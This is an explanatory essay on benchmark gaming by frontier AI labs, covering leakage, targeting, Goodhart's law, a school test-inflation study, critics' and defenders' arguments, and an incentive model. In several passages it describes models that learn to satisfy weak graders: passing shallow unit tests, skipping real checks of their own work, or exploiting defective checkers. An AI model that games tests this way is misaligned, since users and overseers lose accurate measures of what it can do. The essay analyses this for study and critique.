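# Benchmark gaming in frontier AI labs and the case for unpublished internal evaluations

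## What benchmark scores are for and how tests lose their meaning

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), work to raise their models' benchmark scores before release and advertise the scores at launch. Some of this work makes the models more capable, but some of it does little except raise the score. People disagree about how much of the work does little else, and about how to fix the problem. One proposal is that labs should rely on their own unpublished tests.

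### From one task to a percentage

Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, consists of 89 tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system, that a model has to carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having four parts: a written instruction, a container (an isolated copy of a computer system with the files the task needs), a set of automatic tests that check the result, and a reference solution that shows one valid way to complete the task.

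Suppose the instruction is to get a broken program to compile. The model cannot operate a computer by itself, so it works through a harness, the software that runs the model during a test and sets its prompts, tools, number of attempts, and limits on time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The harness gives the model the instruction, types the model's keystrokes into the terminal inside the container, and sends back whatever appears on the screen. This repeats until the model reports that it is done or hits a limit. Automatic tests then run, and the task counts as solved if they pass, regardless of how the model reasoned or how well written its code is.

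The score is the percentage of tasks the model solves. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 36 of the 89 tasks, using the benchmark's own harness. The model solved 21, for a score of 58.33%. One more solved task would have raised the score to 61.11%, so a lead of two points on a small test may mean little.

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness used to test it. The same model may score differently if it gets more time, a better prompt or five attempts instead of one. Its score may also change because its output varies from run to run, so Anthropic runs several trials of each task when it tests agents. The scoring rule can also be wrong. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the one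 the test's makers had in mind. A score can therefore understate or overstate a model's ability even when nobody has tried to game the test.

### Leakage, targeting and gaming

The 89 terminal tasks matter only as a sample for measuring the ability behind them, which testing specialists call the construct. The score reflects that ability only if the model handles the sample tasks as it would any others. A model that saw the answers in training can repeat them from memory and score 100% without being any better at the work, so test items have to stay out of training. Careful researchers apply the same rule to tuning a harness. In the GPT-5.5 example, the researchers let their automated agents try out improvements on 36 of the tasks and kept the other 53, which had a similar mix of difficulty, for the final test.

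Leakage occurs when a benchmark's items or answers end up in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone cheating. For example, someone posts the questions and answers on a web forum, a lab's crawler collects the page along with billions of others, and the lab trains its next model on that data.

Targeting means working toward a particular benchmark without training on its items. Labs now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. A set of automatically graded tasks used this way is called a training environment. Like a benchmark task, each of these tasks needs an instruction, somewhere to work and a checker, so anyone who can write one Terminal-Bench task can write many similar ones to train on. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* discusses training data for terminal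 tasks and uses Terminal-Bench 2.0 as its main measure. Such training may well make a model better at using terminals in general, or it may mainly make it better at the sort of terminal task that people put in benchmarks.

Gaming is anything done to raise a benchmark score that does not raise the underlying ability by as much. A lab that runs its model under ten harness settings and publishes the best result is gaming, even though it did no extra training. If targeting a benchmark raises a score by ten points, but the real improvement is worth only seven, the other three are gaming. Most of the hard disputes are about that split, because outsiders cannot tell which points reflect real improvement.

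### Who relies on the scores

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that benchmarks both measure AI and govern it. In 1987 a poor showing on a US defence agency's speech benchmark contributed to funding for the field drying up, and in 2012 a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, helped restore it. Labs run benchmarks throughout development as an inexpensive way to check whether a change has helped. Buyers use them to choose a model, and investors use them to guess who is ahead.

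The European Union's AI Act also relies on benchmarks in deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues. This occasionally gives a lab a reason to want a low score, but labs usually have a strong incentive to score high. The same review cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

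The public mostly sees benchmark scores in release announcements. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 benchmarks in the announcements for 139 models that 11 companies and institutes released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one builder's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most common, the 2025 problems from the American school mathematics competition AIME, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, were the next most common. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, ranked seventh.

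Builders also disagreed about what the tests measured. Only 53.7% of the announcements that featured LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding benchmark. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Builders had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models. They also kept using a test after problems with it were reported. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of expert questions. More than 60% of that exam's appearances in the announcements came after this estimate.

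Some of this scatter has an innocent explanation, since the sample includes image, audio and video models, and there is little reason to give them the same tests as a chatbot. Baack and colleagues also counted benchmarks without rerunning any, so their count gives no reason to think that a particular score was false. But a company that can pick from more than 200 tests can mislead with accurate scores, and a buyer comparing two models will often find that their makers picked different tests.

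### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists ran into this problem long before AI companies did. In the early 1970s, central banks began to guide policy by the money supply because some measure of it had kept a stable relationship with national income, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on it "for control purposes", as Manheim and Garrabrant quote him in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, Goodhart calls this a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation. The version most people know, "when a measure becomes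 a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart's Law*.

The slogan is catchier than the original but less accurate. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, yet the temperature remains a good measure. The money supply failed because it was only a proxy for what the banks wanted to control. Davies thinks the phrase "teaching to the test" gets the problem backwards, because the fault lies in a test that doesn't measure what you want. For AI, this means that targeting a benchmark would benefit everyone if the benchmark were the work itself, and does more harm the further the benchmark is from that work.

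The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell proposed a more pessimistic law in a 1976 paper, reprinted in a journal as Campbell (2011). The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails they could when their quota was set by weight, and the smallest when it was set by count, which made both the statistics and many of the nails useless. Campbell admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

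Campbell describes a case in Texarkana, where private contractors taught disadvantaged children for a fee that depended on each child's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to items on the final test. Nearly everyone found this scandalous, though the contractors replied that they had agreed to raise the score on that test. Campbell adds that people still debated whether it would have been acceptable to drill the children on similar items from other tests. Teaching the answers corresponds to leakage in AI benchmarks, and drilling on similar items corresponds to targeting. Half a century later, people likewise condemn leakage but disagree about targeting.

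### What happened when a school district changed its test

To measure the damage, which anecdotes can't do, someone has to give the same people a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared them for. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did this with third-graders in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test, "Test C", until 1986, then switched to another, "Test B". It published each school's results, and schools felt the pressure. In 1990 the researchers gave 840 pupils in 36 schools the old Test C.

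Results came as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national midpoint for the spring of third grade and each tenth is a month of schooling. These are the figures for the median school in mathematics:

| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the district's test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
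| 1990 | Test C, which the researchers gave again | 3.83 |

When the test changed in 1987, scores fell by about half a school year, then climbed back. Judging by the district's own figures from 1987 to 1990, its schools appeared to be improving, but scores on the old test, Test C, had fallen by four months. Part of the 1987 drop came from tougher national norms, so the researchers rescored the 1990 Test C results against norms of about the same age as Test B's. The median was 3.7, six months below Test B.

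The design addresses several other explanations for the decline. Pupils might not try on a test that has no consequences, so another group took a parallel form of Test B, with the same design but different questions, a few weeks after the real one. They scored within a month of their official results. Children who had only memorised answers should have done noticeably worse on the new questions, so the schools seem to have trained pupils for the type of test and not for the particular items. In AI terms, this is targeting without leakage. Practice from the first sitting could have hidden a small drop, however. Changes in the pupil population do not explain the decline either, since the average school's minority enrolment barely moved.

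Two further comparisons gave similar results. When the same pupils took both tests, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile in mathematics on Test B and the 51st on Test C. The researchers also wrote a test with Test B's content in a different format, and calibrated it in two other districts to adjust for any difference in difficulty. Pupils scored seven months lower on it. The reading results were less clear. Scores on Test B hardly rose after 1987, and by some measures there was no gap between the two tests.

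Koretz and colleagues had expected the favourable official results to be partly illusory. They concluded that the mathematics results were inflated by as much as eight months of schooling, because the performance did not generalise to other tests. The public wants to know about mathematics, not "mathematics as tested by Test B but not Test C".

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, argues that the evidence for inflated scores is thin and that this study identifies neither the district nor the tests. That criticism is fair. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts feared the political consequences, and one site still withdrew weeks before testing. The study also covered only one grade in one district, and its findings were preliminary. Still, these were ordinary off-the-shelf tests, and a gap of half a school year opened up within four years without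 any sign of stolen answers. Measuring the equivalent gap for AI models requires testing AI models.

### Four positions, and two kinds of unseen test

The debate about AI benchmarks has four main positions. The first is that labs' efforts to raise their scores have made public scores misleading about real utility, meaning how much a model helps with the work people give it. The second is that public scores, though flawed, still carry real information about which models are better and how fast they improve. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, thinks benchmarks are broken but fixable and have driven progress anyway. The third is that labs should guide their work with unpublished internal evaluations, so that marketing departments have no reason to want higher scores. The fourth is that evaluations should be open to outside checks, because labs have an obvious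 reason to grade their own work generously. These positions can overlap, and someone who thinks public scores mislead could favor either unpublished or open evaluations.

People use "private" for two different things, which causes confusion. An internal evaluation is a test that a lab builds and runs for its own decisions and does not publish. For example, a lab might collect 200 bugs from its own code and try every new model on them before deciding what to ship. The lab still knows the items and can still fool itself. A private test is one whose items an outside body keeps from the labs while publishing the results. For example, a university might collect 200 bugs, show them to no lab and post a ranking. The public then gets a score, but has to trust whoever holds the questions.

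## The view that score-improvement work has made public scores misleading

People who think public scores have become misleading mainly argue that frontier labs train models on so many tasks resembling the benchmarks that scores now rise much faster than the models' usefulness. They rarely accuse the labs of training on the answers.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever made a well-known version of this argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lagged far behind. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might apologise, fix it and introduce a second one. When the user pointed out the second bug, the model might bring back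 the first.

Sutskever's explanation starts from how labs choose training data. In pre-training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text, the lab has little to choose because it uses all the text it can get. For reinforcement learning, somebody has to choose particular tasks. "From what I hear," Sutskever said, all the companies have teams that produce new training environments. He thinks these people take inspiration from the evals, often without meaning to, because they want the model to look good at release. If models also generalise poorly, meaning that little of what they learn on one kind of task carries over to another, the model scores well on the evals but disappoints as a product.

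Sutskever compares this to two students of competitive programming, in which people solve short coding puzzles against the clock. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks models are an even more extreme version of the first student, since a lab can collect every competition problem ever written, generate variations and train on all of them.

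The analogy shows how the same score can be evidence of different things. A good result after 100 hours of practice suggests a talent that will show up elsewhere, whereas a good result after 10,000 hours mostly shows that the student practised. An employer can ask a programmer how much they practised, but readers of a launch announcement usually can't find out how many similar tasks the model trained on, so two models with equal scores may deserve quite different levels of confidence.

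But the analogy doesn't show that the practice did any harm. The first student is presumably a better programmer than before, and a model, unlike a student, doesn't have to move on to a career, so it can practise everything else too. Patel made a similar point when he suggested that if skill at competitions doesn't bring good judgement about a real codebase, a lab could add environments that train judgement or look for a training method that transfers skills better. Sutskever prefers the second option, but when Patel asked what the second student had that the first lacked, Sutskever had no more specific name for it than "it".

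He was also tentative about the whole explanation, saying that training inspired by evals "could explain a lot of what's going on" and offering a rival hypothesis, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. Safe Superintelligence had no chatbot competing on the leaderboards, but it had an interest in the argument. The company is betting on new research ideas, which look more promising if its larger competitors' methods produce brittle models.

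### Other critics, and what they sell

Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder who had left the company by then, reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* he describes a "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks". His reason is that automatically graded benchmarks are so easy to turn into training environments. He calls training on the test set "a new art form" and says that teams in the labs "inevitably" build environments close to the benchmarks, which sharply raises a model's ability in the specific areas being tested.

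The usual slang for this is "benchmaxxing". Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, a talk at an engineering conference, defines it as exploiting the gap between what a benchmark rewards and what people prefer. He says that work on the benchmark typically raises both the score and people's ratings of the model's answers at first. After a while the score keeps rising but the ratings level off, and if the lab pushes further, the ratings fall. One of his slides shows a model answering "what time is it?" with bold text, emoji, bullet points and several options.

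Heiner also explains why benchmarks are so vulnerable to this. He estimates that a good set of 1,000 programming tasks would cost $15 million, assuming each task takes an engineer 60 hours at $250 an hour. Replacing a third of the tasks each year, as they become too easy for models, would cost another $5 million a year. Few benchmark makers have that much money, so they use fewer tasks, cheaper labour, public data or AI-written questions, and their tests become less like the work they are meant to measure.

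Heiner works for Surge AI, which sells training data and the services of human experts to AI developers. The company also runs benchmarks, including *DAYJOB* (2026), which tests agents on tax work. Heiner's remedy is to pay skilled people to write and judge the tests, a service his employer sells. Surge AI's *Benchmarks are broken* also favours what the company sells. It says that frontier researchers leave academic benchmarks to "Marketing and Comms" and rely on human evaluation instead, but it names no lab that does so. Heiner's employment doesn't make him wrong about particular tests, and anyone can look up the tasks he criticises, but his account of what happens inside labs needs other support.

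In 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticized competing models as "optimized for benchmarks". Anthropic sells to the same customers as those competitors and also advertises benchmark scores.

Branford and Kraft (2026), two academics who don't sell a model, make the milder claim in *The Benchmark Trap* that benchmarking can cause harm through "individually defensible practices", without anyone setting out to deceive. They discuss the suspicion that developers choose training examples very close to those in SWE-bench, a family of software-repair tests, which would have much the same effect as memorisation. They present this as something people assume, and concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or impossible to prove.

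### From a failed task to a published score

The critics describe a sequence of jobs, most of which sound innocent. Suppose a lab's model solves 60 of the 100 terminal tasks in a benchmark, and the lab wants a higher score before launch.

Someone starts by reading the 40 failures. The model failed all 12 tasks that involved setting up a mail server, ran out of time on eight others, and was marked wrong on five because the automatic checker was faulty. The remaining 15 have nothing in common. So far the team has learned something true about the model without changing it.

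Even here, the team has to decide which failures to fix. In one task Heiner describes from AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, the checker accepts a phone number in only one format, which the instructions don't specify. Anthropic's small Haiku model and its much stronger Fable model both score 20%. By Heiner's account, Fable does the task properly 80% of the time but loses credit when it writes the number in another format. A team could gain as much as 60 points on this task by training Fable to use the expected format, without making it any better at office work.

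Next, the lab pays a contractor to write 2,000 practice tasks about mail servers, none copied from the benchmark, and trains the model on them. The model now solves ten of the 12 mail-server tasks in the benchmark, and its score rises from 60% to 70%. But suppose only 2% of customer requests involve mail servers. If the model used to fail those requests too and now handles them at the same rate as on the benchmark's mail-server tasks, its success rate with customers rises by about 1.7 points.

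From this point, the score begins to overstate the model's ability at terminal work in general. The lab used the 100 tasks, which are only a sample of that work, to decide what to teach, so the model will do better on them than on terminal work as a whole. This happens even though the model did get better at mail servers and its training included no test answers.

A weaker version of this can happen in a lab that buys no such data. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Niederman, Yang and Erdil describe two loops. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In the outer loop, researchers run evals on the latest version, often dozens of times per task to reduce noise, and use the results to decide which training methods to keep. A lab may test hundreds of versions for each one it releases. If public benchmarks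 guide those decisions, the model is gradually fitted to them even though no benchmark-like task ever enters training. All three speakers work at Mechanize, which builds evals and training environments, so they know the field but also profit from complaints about poor data.

The third job is to turn the practice tasks into full training environments in the benchmark's format, which also copies the grader's weaknesses. Niederman and colleagues explain that SWE-bench Verified grades a model's repair with tests that programmers originally wrote to accompany their own changes. Those tests were meant to catch later breakage, not to judge other people's solutions, and they often check very little of what a user would do.

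Erdil, Mechanize's chief technology officer, says he has often seen models build a pop-up window with a text box in which a user can type and click "save". A typical automated test does only that, so the software passes. But a person who drags the mouse to select the text may let go just outside the window. The program treats this as a click elsewhere, closes the window and loses the text. If training rewards only the test result, a model learns to produce software that passes easy tests.

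Mechanize's own GBA Eval shows a similar weakness in a much larger task. It gives a model 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a program that runs the handheld console's games on a computer. The model can compare its work with a perfect emulator. According to Yang, most models only check that a game starts. Stronger ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, may press a button to get past the start menu, but none plays the games. Their emulators usually start games well and go wrong once play begins. This is consistent with Erdil's account of training but doesn't prove it, since models might also skip playing the games because they are bad at it.

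The fourth job doesn't change the model. The team doubles the time limit in the harness, and the model finishes six of the eight tasks on which it had run out of time, which raises the score from 70% to 76%. Winsome Marketing reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that results depend more and more on how many tokens, how much money or how much time a model gets. Customers get the six-point improvement only if they pay for the longer runs.

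Finally, the company decides what to report. It can put the 76% in a chart beside a rival's score from a shorter run, and leave out a test on which the rival did better. In this example the score has risen by 16 points, while a customer on the old time limit would see an improvement of less than two points. The numbers are invented, and the gap would be smaller on a benchmark that matched customers' work more closely. But the example shows that a large gap can arise without leakage or anything that would look like fraud to a colleague.

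### Why effort moves to what is measured

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a standard economic model of this problem, multitask principal-agent analysis, in 1991. In their model, an employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results, and decides how to divide limited effort among the tasks.

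If working more on one task makes it harder to work on the other, as when both must fit into the same working day, a larger bonus for the measured task pulls effort away from the unmeasured one. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about both tasks may do best to offer a small bonus or none, even if the measurement is perfectly accurate. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

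In AI, customers and investors are like the employer, the lab is like the worker, and the bonus is whatever the lab gains from a good score. Silas Alberti, who works on evaluations at the AI coding company Cognition, told The Information that evaluations are important for "convincing customers that our products are better". His remark is first-hand evidence of the commercial motive, though it comes from a smaller company and covers more than public benchmarks.

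In a simple example of this incentive, a lab has 20 engineers, who can work either on abilities that benchmarks test or on untested ones, such as writing maintainable code. *n* engineers working on either kind of ability improve it by 10 × √*n* points, so each extra engineer adds less than the last. Customers value the two kinds of improvement equally. The lab divides its engineers to get the largest reward, which depends on how much weight the market gives to benchmark scores.

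| What the market rewards | Engineers on tested / untested abilities | Tested gain | Untested gain | Total value to customers | Total if half the tested gain carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 10 / 10 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 63.2 | 79.1 |
| Tested abilities count double | 16 / 4 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Tested abilities only | 20 / 0 | 44.7 | 0 | 44.7 | 67.1 |

When the market gives tested abilities double weight, the lab moves six engineers from untested abilities to tested ones. Its benchmark gain rises from 31.6 to 40 points, while the total value to customers falls from 63.2 to 60. Anyone who used scores to choose between this lab and one that split its engineers evenly would pick the one that delivers less value. If only scores count, the benchmark gain rises further and customers lose almost a third of the value.

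The last column changes only one assumption, which is that every two points gained on tested abilities also bring one point on untested ones. The lab that follows the benchmarks with double weight is now slightly better for customers than the lab with the even split. Only the lab that ignores untested work still does clearly worse. So the incentive argument can't settle the matter without something like Sutskever's claim that models generalise poorly, which is about how training works rather than economics.

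Niederman and colleagues describe a similar competition inside the training process, for the limited number of tokens a model can use on a task. Reinforcement learning on poor tasks rewards a model for using those tokens on what the grader will check. Erdil compares this to paying an employee a bonus for particular tasks. Niederman, who leads quality at Mechanize, imagines a programmer whose performance review depends entirely on passing unit tests, which are small automatic checks on pieces of code.

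One result, which many users of coding agents will recognise, is that a model runs a ten-minute command and asks to see only the last ten lines of the output. If the answer isn't there, it runs the whole command again and asks for 30 lines. Erdil says training put strong pressure on models to save tokens and little pressure to save time, and that the habit persists even when users repeatedly tell a model to stop. He is describing his experience and reports no measurements. Still, the example fits Holmström and Milgrom's model well, because training counted tokens and ignored time.

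### What is known about dedicated teams

Critics often say, with more confidence than the public evidence supports, that labs have whole teams for raising benchmark scores.

The most specific documents concern xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Business Insider reported in July 2025, from internal documents, that contractors were training xAI's Grok model on web coding to raise its position on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard where people compare web pages built by two models and vote for the better one. This is clear evidence that the training targeted a leaderboard. It doesn't show how much of any gain was gaming, because training a model to build pages that people prefer may simply make it better at building web pages.

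Vendors' own material shows a market for this kind of work. Surge AI advertises training services, experts and off-the-shelf products. Niederman and colleagues say that labs buy training environments in very large quantities but spend more per task on evals, because researchers rely more heavily on each eval result. That confirms part of what Sutskever had heard. But a lab could buy thousands of environments to make its model better at accounting without looking at a public benchmark.

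Mark Zuckerberg said it was "relatively easy for our team" to tune a version of Meta's Llama 4 to top a popular chatbot leaderboard (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" (Branford and Kraft). These statements carry weight because they are embarrassing admissions by insiders, but they concern one model family, and neither man described a permanent team for such work.

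The most direct claim about permanent teams comes from Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025) that the other big labs have teams whose whole job is to make benchmark scores good, and that Anthropic has none. Brown used to work at OpenAI and presumably knows people at several labs, so he may well be right. But the claim makes his own company look better than its competitors, and he named no team. Sutskever's remark is even weaker evidence, because he said he was repeating what he had heard, and the teams he mentioned make training environments in general. Karpathy writes as though such work were common knowledge and gives no examples.

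None of these people describes a standing team at their own company whose job is to raise public benchmark scores, and there seems to be no first-hand public account of one at any frontier lab. This is only weak evidence that such teams don't exist, since employees sign confidentiality agreements and companies want to avoid bad publicity. Without such accounts, nobody outside the labs can say how many people do this work or how much it costs.

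Staff numbers wouldn't show how large the distortion is anyway. A team of 50 might produce mostly real improvement, while one engineer might add five points with a format fix that doesn't make the model more capable. *AI in 2025*, an essay on an online forum, calls apparent progress an "unknown mixture" of real improvement, hidden contamination and benchmaxxing, among other things. The interviews and documents about lab teams don't show the proportions either.

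### The reply that this is ordinary engineering

Many engineers would consider the five jobs above ordinary work. Programmers find out where a product fails, fix it, test it again and tell customers about the improvement. A lab that refused to examine its model's failures would be negligent. Erdil says that labs change their models every day, and that without evals, researchers trying out a new training method could go "totally off the rails" while believing that it was working.

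Benchmarks can also point to real weaknesses. If a model fails every mail-server task in a test, some customers probably see the same failures. With enough varied benchmarks, a lab that targeted them all would have to improve its models at much of what people want, and it would matter less that its motive was publicity. Labs also take some steps that can only lower their scores, such as blocking access during a test to web pages that contain the answers.

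This reply is right about most of the individual steps, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the same step can be ordinary engineering or gaming depending on how the team does it. Several kinds of evidence would help tell the two apart.

The origin of a lab's task list is one indication of its motive. Suppose two labs each buy 2,000 mail-server tasks, one because its model often fails at customers' mail-server requests and the other because its model failed 12 benchmark items. The training data could be identical, but the first lab has a reason to expect the improvement to matter to customers. It would also have bought the tasks if the benchmark had never existed. Whether a lab would have done so is a fair test of motive for anyone inside the company who can answer honestly.

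Better evidence would come from a second test that nobody had prepared for, the method Koretz and colleagues used on schools. If most of the gain on the target benchmark does not appear on the second test, it was gaming, whatever the team intended. The second test should also use a different grader, because otherwise a model that has only learned to satisfy one type of checker will do well on both.

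Heiner also describes a lab whose score stalls at around 80% because the remaining 20% of the tasks are defective. An engineer who finds such tasks would normally report them and leave them out. If a model's score instead rises to 90%, the model must be passing at least half of the defective tasks, which is too many to explain by a few lucky guesses. It may have learned what the faulty checkers expect.

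Labs hold most of this evidence. They know why they commissioned a set of tasks, which tests their researchers consulted during development, and how the model scored on the tests they didn't consult. A lab that wanted to rebut the charge of benchmaxxing could publish a comparison of scores on the two groups of tests for a single release. Outsiders can produce only one part of the evidence themselves, by running the finished model on an unseen test.

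## The view that public scores remain informative

Defenders of public benchmarks accept most of the facts in the critics' case. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt lists the usual complaints, including gaming and Goodhart's law, and writes, "All of this is true." Hardt is puzzled that the field still made enormous progress by pursuing higher benchmark scores. Under statistical theory, test sets should be kept hidden. Machine learning researchers put them on the internet, and competing teams downloaded popular ones millions of times, which should have made the scores worthless.

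Other defenders build tests or training tasks themselves. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research organisation that creates and runs AI benchmarks, said on its podcast in May 2026 that this was almost a "golden age of benchmarking". Florian Brand, who works at Prime Intellect, a company that makes training environments, gave a talk in 2026 called *LLM benchmarks in the time of agents*. Both have a professional stake in benchmarks, and some of the critics have a stake in replacing them.

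### How they read a score

Burnham reads scores literally. GPQA Diamond consists of self-contained, graduate-level science questions, so a model that does well on it can answer such questions. Burnham thinks this inference is safe "short of abject cheating", and that people make mistakes when they infer more. For example, OpenAI's GDPval tests models on professional tasks, and its name encouraged people to expect that a high score would show up in economic statistics. But in these tasks, the model receives all the documents it needs and produces a single piece of work, which is much tidier than most jobs.

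Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski is less comfortable with this view. If a score is informative about "similar" tasks, somebody has to decide which tasks count as similar. Adamczewski admits that in 2020 he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy far more than such models did. He suspects that something about long, messy work makes it hard to turn into a benchmark, though he still thinks benchmarks are useful.

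Brand cares most about how people run the tests. He compared three reported scores for the model Kimi K2 on SWE-bench Verified and found that the choice of harness alone moved the score by 15 points, which he equates with six to nine months of progress. He concludes that scores are comparable only when one organisation runs every model under the same settings. On this reading, although a percentage on its own means little, a benchmark can show which model is stronger.

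Brand also thinks the biggest problem with current benchmarks is that they underestimate models. One model officially scored 0% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, under rules that forbid harnesses. Someone then ran it in OpenAI's coding tool Codex for 12 hours, at a cost of hundreds of dollars, and it scored 61%. The comparison is loose because the 61% covers only the public puzzles.

Brand's other example compares two benchmarks that ask a model to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. ProgramBench allows six hours and gives no feedback from the tests, and when Brand spoke, models could fully rebuild almost none of the programs. MirrorCode, which Brand helped make with Epoch AI and others, shows the model some of the tests and sets no time limit. Models could do most of that work, although a single task might use more than 100 million tokens. Someone who saw only the ProgramBench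 scores would have badly underestimated what models could do with a larger budget.

### Targeting a good benchmark builds the skill it measures

Davies's objection to Goodhart's law implied that targeting a test does no harm if the test is the work itself. Prime Intellect generated more than 4,000 tasks in which a model must call software tools to solve a user's problem. Brand reports that training on them raised scores on several tool-calling benchmarks. This training counts as targeting, but it probably also made the model better at calling tools.

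This argument works best for tests like FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. A lab that trains hard to do well on it will end up solving problems that mathematicians wanted solved, so its motive will matter little.

For most benchmarks, the argument assumes that the easiest way to raise the score is to learn the skill being tested. The researcher shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that this is often untrue. For example, MMMU Pro is meant to test whether a model understands images, but at least half of its questions can be answered without looking at the images. PostTrainBench, a test of automated AI research, gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a small model. The two agents with the best scores usually trained the small model to imitate a stronger model's answers. A lab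 that already has the strongest model has no stronger one to imitate, so a high score is poor evidence that an agent could help such a lab improve its own models.

The argument would fail for a particular benchmark if models improved a lot on it but barely improved on an unfamiliar test of the same skill. Wang and Heckel (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They found that a 27-point average lead for fine-tuned mathematics models nearly vanished once the base model was given similar practice.

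Correlations between benchmark scores don't show how far practice on one kind of task carries over to others. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single "general capability" dimension accounts for about half the variation in scores, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. One explanation Epoch offers is a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a lab that improves it for one purpose improves it for all. The other is a "contingent" world, where the abilities are separate but the scores look much the same because labs work to improve each of them.

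Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent world, because its second, much weaker dimension is how much a model resembles Claude. Anthropic's models were good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics, which fits the company's known focus on coding. More recently, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern, though the mathematics gap may be closing. A buyer would want a benchmark to reveal this kind of relative strength, but the same pattern would also appear if Anthropic had targeted coding tests.

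Even in a contingent world, targeting benchmarks can build real skills, but mainly the ones that labs have paid to develop. That is some reassurance for a company that wants help with ordinary bug fixes, but not for one with an unusual task, because a good score on other tasks would be little evidence of how well a model would do on that one.

### Rankings survive inflation if all labs inflate alike

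Hardt's case for rankings comes from image classification. During the 2010s, researchers competed on the ImageNet benchmark and on CIFAR-10, a much smaller test with tiny pictures. Models ranked in largely the same order on both. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets, so Hardt calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

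Gaming doesn't change the order of two models as long as the difference in score inflation is smaller than the real difference in ability. Suppose model A would score 60% on a test without gaming and model B would score 55%. If both labs inflate their scores by ten points, the public sees 70% and 65%, and A is still ahead. If B's lab inflates its score by 16 points and A's by ten, B leads by 71% to 70%. A 20-point lead is therefore much safer than a two-point one.

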